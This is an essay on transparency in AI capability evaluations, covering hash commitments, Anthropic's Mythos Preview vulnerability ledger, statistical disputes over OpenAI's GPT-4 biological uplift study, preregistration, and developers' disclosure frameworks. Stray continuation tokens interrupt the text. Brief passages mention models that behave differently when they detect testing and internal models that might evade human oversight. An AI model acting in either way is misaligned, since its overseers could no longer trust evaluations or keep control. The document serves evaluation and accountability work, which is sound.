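On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's public table listed more than 40 reports still within their deadline and six that had passed it without a patch. Five of those six concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. The oldest dated from 17 March. Ian McKellar, commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), had warned that Google benefits when it lowers confidence in competitors' products, so the team's credibility depends on treating Google's products the same way. The table is good evidence that it does, and also evidence that publicity alone hasn't made Google's engineers meet the deadline.

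### How a hash commitment works

Until the deadline, the finder claims to have something that nobody else can see. A hash commitment lets outsiders check later that the finder had it all along. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code. The same file always produces the same code, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the code or construct two different files with the same code.

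Suppose the company in the invented biology study writes its report in April but wants to wait until October to publish it. In April it computes the report's code and posts only the code. When it posts the report in October, anyone can run the same function on it and compare the codes. If they match, the company has not altered the text since April.

The hidden text must be hard to guess. If the company had committed to a file containing only "Uplift: 18 points", a stranger could compute the codes for every whole number from −100 to 100 and find the match in well under a second. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file, since a stranger would then have to guess that number too. The company reveals the random number along with the report.

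A company could also cheat by committing to two opposite reports in April, then revealing only the one that suited it in October. Outsiders therefore need a complete list of the company's commitments, and the company must eventually open or explain every code. Outsiders also need to know when the company posted each code, which is easiest to establish if someone outside the company keeps a copy.

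### The Mythos Preview announcement

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at attacking software to release publicly. It published some of the evidence that the model was dangerous, and gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their own systems first.

In their technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws and could find and exploit new ones in every major operating system and web browser. They described a few flaws that vendors had already patched, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on old Firefox flaws, the model wrote 181 working attacks, while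 Anthropic's previous model had written two in several hundred attempts.

Carlini and colleagues said they could describe so few because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched. As a substitute they posted hash commitments to 15 documents and promised to reveal each one within 135 days of reporting the flaw. A footnote warned that the hashes proved nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". (An empty file would actually be easy to spot, because anyone can compute its hash, but a file of nonsense would not.)

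A later passage in the same post shows that the 99% figure referred to "potential" vulnerabilities, most of which no human had confirmed. The post reported contractors' results for 198 of them.

### The charge of hype and the case against it

Anthropic had a commercial reason to make the model sound impressive, and critics asked for better evidence. The security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". They wanted to know how often the model raised false alarms, because a tool that reports thousands of imaginary flaws still needs skilled people to check its reports. They also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. Other critics pointed to Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, said that Mythos Preview had helped it find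 271 flaws. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that Mozilla's official notice credited Claude with only three.

Schneier and Lie did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and they took its decision to hold the model back as a sign of seriousness. The best evidence for the company comes from people who had to act on the results. Mozilla's engineers fixed the 271 flaws, more than ten times the number they had found with an earlier Claude model. One entry in a security notice can cover many bugs. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. These results appear in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update the company wrote itself, and it could have left out less flattering results. But Mozilla and a government institute would gain little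 from inventing the ones it included.

The critics asked whether the flaws are real and numerous and, separately, whether the model is far ahead of its rivals. Aisle's work addresses only the second question, and it is weak evidence because a flaw is easier to find once somebody has published it. Anthropic's own records can help answer only the first.

### Testing both sides against the ledger

On 22 May, Anthropic launched a public dashboard with a disclosure ledger, a list of hash commitments for the flaws it has reported or plans to report. It covers open-source software, but not the more than ten thousand serious flaws that Anthropic says its Glasswing partners found in their own systems. Anthropic at first required partners to keep their findings confidential but relaxed the rule after criticism, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

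On 2 November Anthropic had 7,349 entries in the ledger. It had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, the people who look after open-source programs, and knew of patches for 629. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them valid. Newer counts don't seem to exist, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still used the same totals on 30 November.

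VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has followed the ledger since its launch. The table compares figures from the first update after the launch, in late August, with those from November. The August review counts come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), and the other August figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity. The November counts of fixed, withdrawn and duplicate entries come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

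| | August update | November update |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by outside firms | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 4,576 (91.4%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Ledger entries | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Entries marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Entries withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Entries marked duplicate | 2 | about 1,654 |

These records don't support the claim that the flaws were mostly imaginary. Even by the critics' lowest count, maintainers fixed 217 flaws, and they have no reason to patch flaws that don't exist. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches and its ledger lists 217, possibly because the ledger includes few details about a flaw until its disclosure window closes, even if a patch is already out. A low patch count also doesn't show that few of the flaws were real, because most maintainers are volunteers and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

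The claims about severity held up less well. In April the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports. By 22 May reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for only 62.4%, though the two figures measure slightly different things. Anthropic published the lower figure and used it to project nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software. Its April claim of thousands was therefore plausible, but it was a projection that no hash could verify.

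VulnCheck's measure of importance is also doubtful. The company linked 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic this year, about 0.5% of the total, and found that attackers had used only two. The project is meant to fix flaws before attackers use them, so little use by attackers could equally be a sign of success.

### Why 94.2% may not hold for the rest

Reviewers have checked about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates. These are not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look serious. A second copy of the model may screen out weak findings before outside reviewers see the rest. Some types of flaw are also much easier to confirm than others. Software tools can detect memory errors almost perfectly, but nobody has an equivalent test for mistakes in a program's logic.

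Anthropic's "valid" category is also broad, since it includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and those that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms that make these judgments also work for Anthropic. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, the June instalment of VulnCheck's series, identified several patches that appeared to be older than Anthropic's reports, so some of the flaws were real but not new.

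New reviews alone can't explain why the share of reviewed findings judged valid rose from 91.4% to 94.2%. Between late August and 2 November, the number of reviewed findings rose by 1,368 and the number judged valid rose by 1,433. At least 65 older findings must therefore have moved from invalid to valid or dropped out of the count. There may be a good reason, such as a firm correcting its mistakes, but a reader who sees only the percentage would assume the model had improved.

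Results from Anthropic's free scanning service, which sends findings to projects without human review, suggest that unreviewed findings are weaker. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the service were not vulnerabilities. If 44% of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates were valid, as at curl, the total would be about 20,000 real flaws. If 94.2% were valid, it would be nearly 36,000. Neither figure is reliable, because one project can't represent hundreds. Anthropic could settle the question fairly cheaply by having outsiders check a random 300 of the unreviewed candidates, which would give the true rate to within about six percentage points.

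### What a ledger can prove

Once Anthropic reveals an entry, anyone can confirm that its text matches the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* lists the contents of the hidden file, including the description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a code for the demonstration attack. An outsider could not guess all of this, even after finding the same flaw. The company also promises never to remove a hash, and outsiders can check this by keeping copies of the published hashes.

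The hash proves only that Anthropic had fixed the text by the time the hash appeared. The "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date on which it computed or posted the hash. The hash also doesn't prove that the flaw is real or important. A maintainer has to reproduce the flaw to establish that it is real, and people often disagree about how important a flaw is. The ledger covers only about a fifth of the candidates. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, outsiders see a hash and a date but never learn what the claim was.

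The ledger does show delays. Early in June, Garrity counted ten unpublished flaws that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit and 168 more that would reach it within a month. On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some serious flaws were still unpublished after their deadline. It did not say how many. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days and said it would then publish the flaws.

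It is hard to say whether Anthropic broke its rule. Its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, commits it only to "aim" to publish on time, and lets it adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances. Project Zero's terms are much less flexible. Anthropic doesn't seem to have delayed publication out of self-interest, though, since critics were accusing it of having too little to show. Publishing would have helped its reputation but endangered people who use the unpatched software.

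From January 2027, Anthropic will cut its disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, because other models increasingly find the same flaws. The new limits apply only to new reports, so maintainers keep the time they already have for earlier ones. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that the limits exclude findings no human has reviewed and that Anthropic hasn't said which deadline applies to those.

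### What would work for biology tests

An AI developer could easily copy Project Zero's early notices by posting the model version, the type of test and the date it would publish the results whenever it began a biology test. If it did this for every model, an attacker would learn almost nothing from the notices, because everyone would expect the tests.

The deadline is harder to copy because a method for growing a dangerous virus can't be patched. A patch makes a software flaw much less dangerous within weeks, and after that the details help defenders more than attackers. A developer can add safeguards to its model, but a published method would still work with another model, or with none. Project Zero's defence of publishing unpatched flaws also fails here, because it depends on a patch following soon and on attackers having plenty of similar flaws to choose from. The deadline should therefore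 apply only to the success rates and the conclusion, which are all that the invented study's rule makes public.

Hash commitments make this division practical. The developer would write one file with the results and another with the hazardous details, add a different random number to each, and post the hash code of each file. It would publish the results file on the deadline but never the hazardous one. A government institute could read the hazardous file, recompute its code and confirm that it matched the posted one. The random numbers matter more here than in Anthropic's ledger, because a biology test may have only three possible conclusions.

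The rule for vendors who deny that a flaw matters would also work well for capability results. A developer that concludes its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons can hardly claim that the success rates are too dangerous to publish, though it might still have a good reason to keep the test questions secret.

Checking the results would be harder. A maintainer who doubts a reported flaw can run the demonstration attack and see whether the program crashes. A reviewer can't quickly repeat a study of 200 volunteers, and would need access to the data and perhaps to the laboratory.

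Project Zero's deadline also has force because the team reports flaws in other companies' products, and Apple or Microsoft can't stop it from publishing. A developer testing its own model is both finder and vendor, so it can grant itself more time. The closest equivalent would be an outside tester that holds the results and has the right to publish them on the agreed date without the developer's consent.

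## AI evaluations planned in public and those that were not

Few AI evaluations have had a plan that outsiders could read before the results came out. OpenAI's study of biological weapons, published in January 2024, had no public plan, but the company released enough numbers for critics to see how much its main conclusion depended on a single statistical choice.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and biological threats

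OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 100 people. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group the internet alone and the other half the internet and GPT-4, then its best model. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI asked everyone to complete five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, and expert graders marked the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

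Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Their answers were also more complete, by 0.82 and 0.41 points. The model made no clear difference to originality, speed or how hard people found the tasks. On almost every task, more people in the GPT-4 groups reached 8 out of 10 for accuracy, OpenAI's threshold for increased concern. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

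The dispute was over how OpenAI decided which results were statistically significant. To account for running many tests, the company applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. The accuracy scores alone allow ten comparisons (five tasks in each of two groups), so correcting for all ten would lower the threshold to 0.5%.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected that the correction for multiple comparisons suits researchers who search through many unrelated results, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, which was whether the model makes people more accurate. OpenAI seems to have known that the answer depended on the correction. *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* quotes press coverage that pointed to a footnote saying that GPT-4 gave participants a "statistically significant" advantage in total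 accuracy.

| Way of reading the data | Result | Headline it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for multiple comparisons | Nothing reaches significance | No reliable uplift |
| Test total accuracy once | Significant advantage with GPT-4 | GPT-4 helps people plan attacks |
| Count the accuracy comparisons that favour GPT-4 | 9 of 10 | GPT-4 helps at nearly every stage |
| Count experts scoring 8 or more on the formulation task | 4 of 25 with GPT-4, 1 of 25 without | GPT-4 makes experts four times as likely to succeed |

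The alarming readings of the results have weaknesses too. If GPT-4 made no difference and the five successes on the formulation task fell at random among the 50 experts, four or more would land in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Marcus also noted that more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But OpenAI set the same 50 people every task, so a few unusually able people in one group could raise its results on all five. A test that allowed for differences in either direction would also double the probability to 1 in 16, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Marcus had also seen the data before choosing what to emphasise.

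Little suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead. Marcus guessed that the error was inadvertent, and the company published the averages and counts that he used to criticize it. In its discussion section, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to find dangerous information and warned against relying on statistical significance alone. Most people saw only the reassuring headline, though. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) thought that "at most a mild uplift" might overstate the findings. He made a similar complaint about a RAND Corporation study, which concluded that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack but had tested only people's ability to write a plan for one.

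### What a registered plan would have settled

Suppose OpenAI had registered one main outcome, each person's average accuracy over the five tasks, and had named 1 point as the smallest uplift that would worry it. Suppose also that the experts' averages had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a guess for illustration. With 25 experts in each group, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/25), or about 0.42 points, and the 95% confidence interval around the 0.88-point difference runs from 0.03 to 1.73.

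As a single planned test, this result would be just significant, with a p-value of about 4%. If OpenAI counted experts and students as two tests, the threshold would drop from 5% to 2.5% and the result would not be significant. A registered plan would have fixed the number of tests before anyone knew which number would make the result significant.

It would also have made statistical significance less important. The experts' interval and the students' interval (about −0.6 to 1.1, if the students' scores varied as much as the experts') both include 1 point. Under the three-way rule from the invented biology study, OpenAI would have had to report that it couldn't tell whether GPT-4 gave a worrying amount of help, and that it needed more participants. OpenAI wrote something close to this in the discussion section, but under the rule it would have been the headline.

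OpenAI could also have registered the Bonferroni correction. Critics would still have called it the wrong test, but they could have said so before the study ran, and nobody could have suspected the company of choosing the correction to suit the result. Registering the 1-point threshold would not have made it less arbitrary, since OpenAI admitted that it didn't know what size of effect would be meaningful.

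Strict corrections guard against hype but make false reassurance more likely. Under the same assumptions, a single test would detect a true uplift of 1 point about 64% of the time, but only 29% of the time with a correction for ten tests. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore want researchers to reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend enough participants to detect the smallest worrying effect 95% of the time, which here would take about 60 experts in each group. Researchers should also report results with and without corrections. To claim safety, they should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect larger than a limit set beforehand.

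Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to measure uplift as a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. Ratios are easy to understand but unstable in small studies. On OpenAI's formulation task, the ratio was 4. It would have been 2 if one more expert had succeeded without GPT-4, and infinite if none had. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. Because one person's result can change the ratio this much, a plan needs to set the number of participants as well as the measure.

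### Trials that registered their plans

The research group Active Site led a randomised trial between June and August 2025 in which 153 novices did laboratory work instead of writing answers. The group registered its plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which participants had AI help. The tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half the participants could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models.

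The registered main outcome was completing the whole workflow. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. Active Site published this as a null result. The numbers are too small to show that AI gives no help, since an interval around the ratio of the two rates runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.8.

As in OpenAI's study, most secondary results leaned the other way. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The paper labels this analysis post hoc, meaning that the researchers devised it after seeing the data. Readers may still find it more informative than the main result,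 but unlike readers of OpenAI's study, they can tell which claim the trial was designed to test.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four experiments on a different harmful capability. An AI argued for conspiracy theories, and the researchers corrected the false claims before participants left. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's ethics committee reviewed the work. The researchers registered the designs and main analyses of the first, second and fourth studies. The third repeated the second, except that they told the AI to be truthful. They had planned this change before collecting any data, but labelled all the third study's results exploratory because they hadn't registered it separately. This was stricter than necessary, and much better than claiming a registration that nobody can find.

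Neither project shows that registration makes people publish results they would rather hide. A null result in a biology trial is good news for AI developers, and academics who find that AI can spread conspiracy theories have a striking paper to publish. A better test would be a registered study in which a developer's own product appeared dangerous just before launch.

### Working out the permitted claim in advance

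In many safety tests, testers send a model hundreds of harmful requests, with no human volunteers involved, and count how often it complies. A clean result, in which the model never complies, may mean only that they sent too few requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that a company can calculate before the test how much it could conclude from a clean result.

The calculation compares a model that complies with harmful requests at some rate with a safer one that complies half as often. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a run of 520 requests without a failure is about 14 times as likely with the safer model, which is strong evidence. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean run is only 1.3 times as likely, so it gives the company almost no evidence. Once the higher rate falls below about 1 in 70,000, even a clean run of 100,000 requests less than doubles the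 odds in favour of the safer model.

A company could put these figures in its plan and list the claims it may make if the tests find no failures. After 520 requests without a failure, it could say that the model probably fails less than once in every hundred attempts, but not that the model is safe against a rare catastrophic request. An audit of eight existing test suites in the same paper found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for the rarest ones.

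Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts, but only if their methods work better on dangerous models than on safe ones. One failed attempt with a method that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones gives more evidence than several thousand routine requests. If the method succeeds against 90% of both, a failure isn't evidence either way. Companies often report only the success rate, which doesn't show which case applies. Testers should explain in their plan how they know their method can tell dangerous models from safe ones, for example by first trying it on models known to be dangerous or safe.

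### Standards for reports and plans

Declaring in advance what would overturn a conclusion is only one item in STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues. It covers six topics: the threat, the design and grading of the test, the effort to draw out the model's abilities, the model's scores, the comparison with human performance, and the interpretation of the results. The full rubric is for chemical and biological question sets, and an appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies.

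OpenAI's 2024 study predates the standard but would do well on most of the checklist's topics. OpenAI described the participants, the blinded grading and the version of GPT-4 it used, and acknowledged what the study couldn't show. The study would lose marks on interpretation because OpenAI set 8 out of 10 as the threshold for concern about an individual's score but didn't specify how many people had to reach it before OpenAI would change its conclusion.

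Two other items on the checklist concern hype and rushed analysis. A report should predict how models will perform in the near future and say how long staff had to interpret the results before release. A company that has predicted a capability can't easily present it as a shock later. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a clear account of a weak test can still score well.

STREAM describes what the final report should contain, while PREP-Eval, from Carro and colleagues, describes the order of work. Evaluators first set their goals, then design the evaluation, then write a project plan, and register all three before going further. They can return to an earlier stage at any point, but must document and justify every departure from the plan. One round of evaluation may also lead them to revise their goals and begin another.

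Suppose a better version of the model arrives in the invented biology study after 60 of the 200 people have finished. PREP-Eval would let the company switch if it recorded the change and the reason. A careful plan would also require the company to report the first 60 people's results separately, because a company could otherwise change models whenever the early results looked bad.

Carro and colleagues designed the protocol for any AI evaluation but think it is most useful to small and medium-sized teams without their own procedures. The developers that test for dangerous capabilities have procedures, but their reports omit much of what a plan would show. According to Carro and colleagues, recent system cards from some of the largest developers contain very little about why the company chose its benchmarks or whether it ran others without reporting them.

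Public databases can't easily fill that gap. Reuel and colleagues used a preregistered review of 52 papers to develop their reporting framework, which includes registration of the design. But their catalogue of AI results, assembled from existing databases, leaves decisions made before a run to separate registration systems. They reasoned that asking for information nobody normally publishes would discourage evaluators from taking part. The choice is sensible, but readers of the catalogue can't tell whether a result followed a plan.

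Agreement on general principles has come faster than agreement on registration. According to the AI Security Institute, the international network of government institutes agrees that evaluators must specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. The network had finished its first guidance document by the time members met in Seoul in 2026. Stating a purpose is useful, but it commits evaluators to much less than stating what would change their minds.

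Evals-Consensus, a project to develop shared evaluation practices, released its first guidance in June 2026 after a public consultation and a Delphi process, in which participants answer questionnaires over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter, reported that the guidance covers constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, and that signatories from several sectors endorsed it. Endorsing good practice in general is easier than depositing a plan for one's own next test.

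Academic publishers have direct power over the people who submit papers to them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests that conferences and journals encourage or require registration, or at least make authors who haven't registered explain why. Reviewers would ask whether the authors shared the model and prompts in advance, and how many configurations they tried. Asking about configurations would help expose authors who ran many tests and published only one. The proposal wouldn't affect system cards, which developers publish on their own websites without a journal's approval.

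### Objections to a registry

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a registry linked to a journal that would accept papers whatever their results. The post also lists problems with the idea and concludes that it is probably not worthwhile. For example, the registry might draw attention to hazardous research. Leaving such research out could be just as revealing, because a novice could look for the gaps. The author notes that this argument is too broad, since it would count against any clear overview of a field.

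A more serious problem arises when a registered study produces a dangerous result. Researchers shouldn't have to publish it, but if they publish nothing, anyone who reads the registry can guess why, as economic models of disclosure predict.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes run a secure registry where researchers would deposit their study plans. Independent experts would review the methods before data collection began, and only approved people could read the files. Auditors could then check a finished study against its plan without exposing sensitive protocols to attackers.

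The public would have to trust the institute, though, and an institute that depends on companies for early access to models may be reluctant to embarrass them. It could reduce the need for trust by publishing, for every study, the date of the plan, the company, the broad subject, the deadline and whether the company has met it. Readers could then see when a result was missing without learning the method.

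In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) suggests that before training a model, a company should state the capabilities it expects, whether it expects to approach a risk threshold, which teams will test the model and how many weeks they will have. Outsiders could later check whether the company had done what it said. The company would share some of this information only with governments. Belfield expects this to take little extra work, because companies must already have the information, and sees no competition problem if they give it to governments and not to rivals.

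Keeping the details secret may also protect the test. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, David Manheim, head of methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus, discusses models that change their behaviour when they detect that they are being tested. A public plan containing the test questions could make this worse, since a later model might train on them. A secure registry or a hash commitment avoids this problem.

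Another objection is that plans go out of date. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that new models appear from week to week, while a large human study can take months. Testers can partly address this by registering a procedure instead of a list of settings. For example, a plan could commit them to spending 40 hours improving their prompts on practice questions, then using the best prompt once on the real ones. They could adapt to a new model but could not keep adjusting until they liked the real score.

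Vaccaro and colleagues also propose using past human studies to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift crosses a threshold. This requires enough comparable studies, and they say the existing ones are too small and too different from one another to compare.

Registration also suits exploratory work poorly. An expert who probes a model without a script may find a danger that nobody had thought to test for, and it would go unpublished under a rule that allowed only planned findings. A better rule, suggested by how the conspiracy researchers handled their third study, is to publish the unplanned finding, label it as exploratory and register a follow-up. If the finding is a dangerous capability, the company should still act on it at once, because precautions don't require as much proof as a scientific claim.

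The remaining objections are practical. A registry needs competent reviewers, who may have better uses for their time, and a failed experiment is weak evidence if the people who ran it were inexperienced. Researchers also gain little from writing up null results for a journal that their colleagues don't read. The registry proposal suggests two smaller steps: small grants for writing up negative results, and public support from senior researchers for publishing them. These might help academics and independent researchers, but they would have little effect on a large developer, which can easily afford to write up a result and has other reasons for keeping it private.

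## What AI developers and laws promise to publish

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of passable English. The company said it would not release the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Instead it published a technical paper and a version about a twelfth the size. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

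When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, it had not defined what a model would have to do to be withheld. In its 2018 charter it had said only that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future. It also published no test of whether GPT-2 made any of the feared abuses easier. Critics therefore had nothing to check the decision against, and many questioned OpenAI's motive. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce.

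OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had already built and released a model of the same size. The lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't show whether the delay was sensible. If OpenAI had said in February what evidence would end the delay, its critics could have argued about whether that was the right evidence to require.

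*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) suggested that AI researchers borrow release practices from biosafety and computer security. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with company and university members, asked researchers to describe the risks of their work in their papers and asked laboratories to review those risks earlier. Both proposals concerned research papers and left authors to judge, case by case, what to say about a dangerous capability.

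### Company promises against the seven parts

Developers began to write standing policies in 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, each promised governments to publish a safety framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these documents as a foundation for the laws that followed in California, New York and the European Union.

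The table sets the main texts against the seven parts of a publication rule.

| Part | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Seoul commitments (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The calendar, the release of a much more capable model, or a finding that an internal model is much riskier | A major release, or evidence that an earlier risk judgement no longer holds | A finding that a model has reached a critical capability and poses a material risk that safeguards don't cover | None tied to a test |
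| Content | Test results, safeguards, overall risk, and why the benefits justify it | Scope of testing, results for each risk category, reasons for release | May include test results and plans for safeguards | How the company is carrying out its commitments |
| Audience | The public; at least 200 employees see the full text | The public | Governments | The public, with more detail for trusted bodies such as the home government |
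| Deadline | Every 3 to 6 months, at release, or within 30 days of the finding | At launch; a decision on updates every six months | None | None for results |
| Permitted exceptions | Legal duties, intellectual property, public safety, privacy, and reasons not listed | Whatever the company finds necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety | Proprietary and sensitive information | Details that would raise risk, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighs the public benefit |
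| Who decides | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | The company | The company | Each company |
| Changes | The board approves them; Anthropic publishes them by the day they take effect | OpenAI publishes material changes to the newer framework, with reasons, within 30 days | The company may revise its disclosure process over time | No procedure |

Anthropic makes the most detailed promises. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Each risk report must cover every publicly available model and include the models' capability test results. Anthropic must also discuss whether it thinks it has crossed its thresholds. If it regards a model as a significant risk, it has promised to say so, even if competitors' models are about as dangerous.

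Each risk report describes Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after that date could be out for about seven months before a risk report covers it. This delay matters less for big advances, because Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed.

The rule for unreleased models is weaker. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination, which leaves a loophole similar to the one drug trial sponsors have.

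This 30-day rule also covers only the risks that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend or will automate AI research. A finding that an unreleased model is unusually helpful with biological weapons does not by itself oblige Anthropic to publish anything. A plausible reason is that outsiders can't use an internal model, but someone could steal it, and Anthropic counts theft among the ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe. A model that good at biology might well also pose one of the two risks the rule covers, but the public would depend on Anthropic to judge whether it did.

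Anthropic's reasons for redaction "include but are not limited to" the four in the table. Two of them, legal duties and intellectual property, cover contracts with other companies, trade secrets and "other confidential business information", which could describe almost anything a company would prefer not to publish. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists, so readers can at least count them. It also aims to give a brief reason for each, but warns that many of these will be "very high-level". The revision that added the disclosure duty also narrowed access inside the company. All staff with ordinary clearance used to be entitled to the full report. Now Anthropic has to show it to only 200 people, and the rest get a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and to the sensitivity of some of the material. In some circumstances, it must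 also show the full report to outside reviewers.

Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. It logs every change and keeps the earlier versions online, so outsiders can see what changed. Unlike the rule for the invented biology study, the policy doesn't prevent a change from applying to a test already under way. In 2024 Anthropic stopped naming its decisive tests in advance. It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger precautions too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This is a fair description of a fast-moving field, but it means that Anthropic can decide which tests count after seeing the scores.

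### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework for its own purposes and its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations. In the Preparedness Framework, it promises to publish, with each major release, its reasons for releasing the model and its test results for each risk category it tracks. If a model has crossed the company's "high" threshold, OpenAI also describes the safeguards.

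OpenAI's newer framework covers models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. An internal model is covered when there is a risk that it will evade human oversight. As at Anthropic, the ability to help with weapons doesn't bring an internal model under the framework. OpenAI records its assessment in a model report and publishes details at launch in a system card or similar document.

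OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as showing the least a model can do, so it should expect to discover new capabilities in models already on sale. For models covered by European law, it will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. It also decides every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It will not consider one necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that launches new models every month or two could use the last exemption often, while people kept using the old model.

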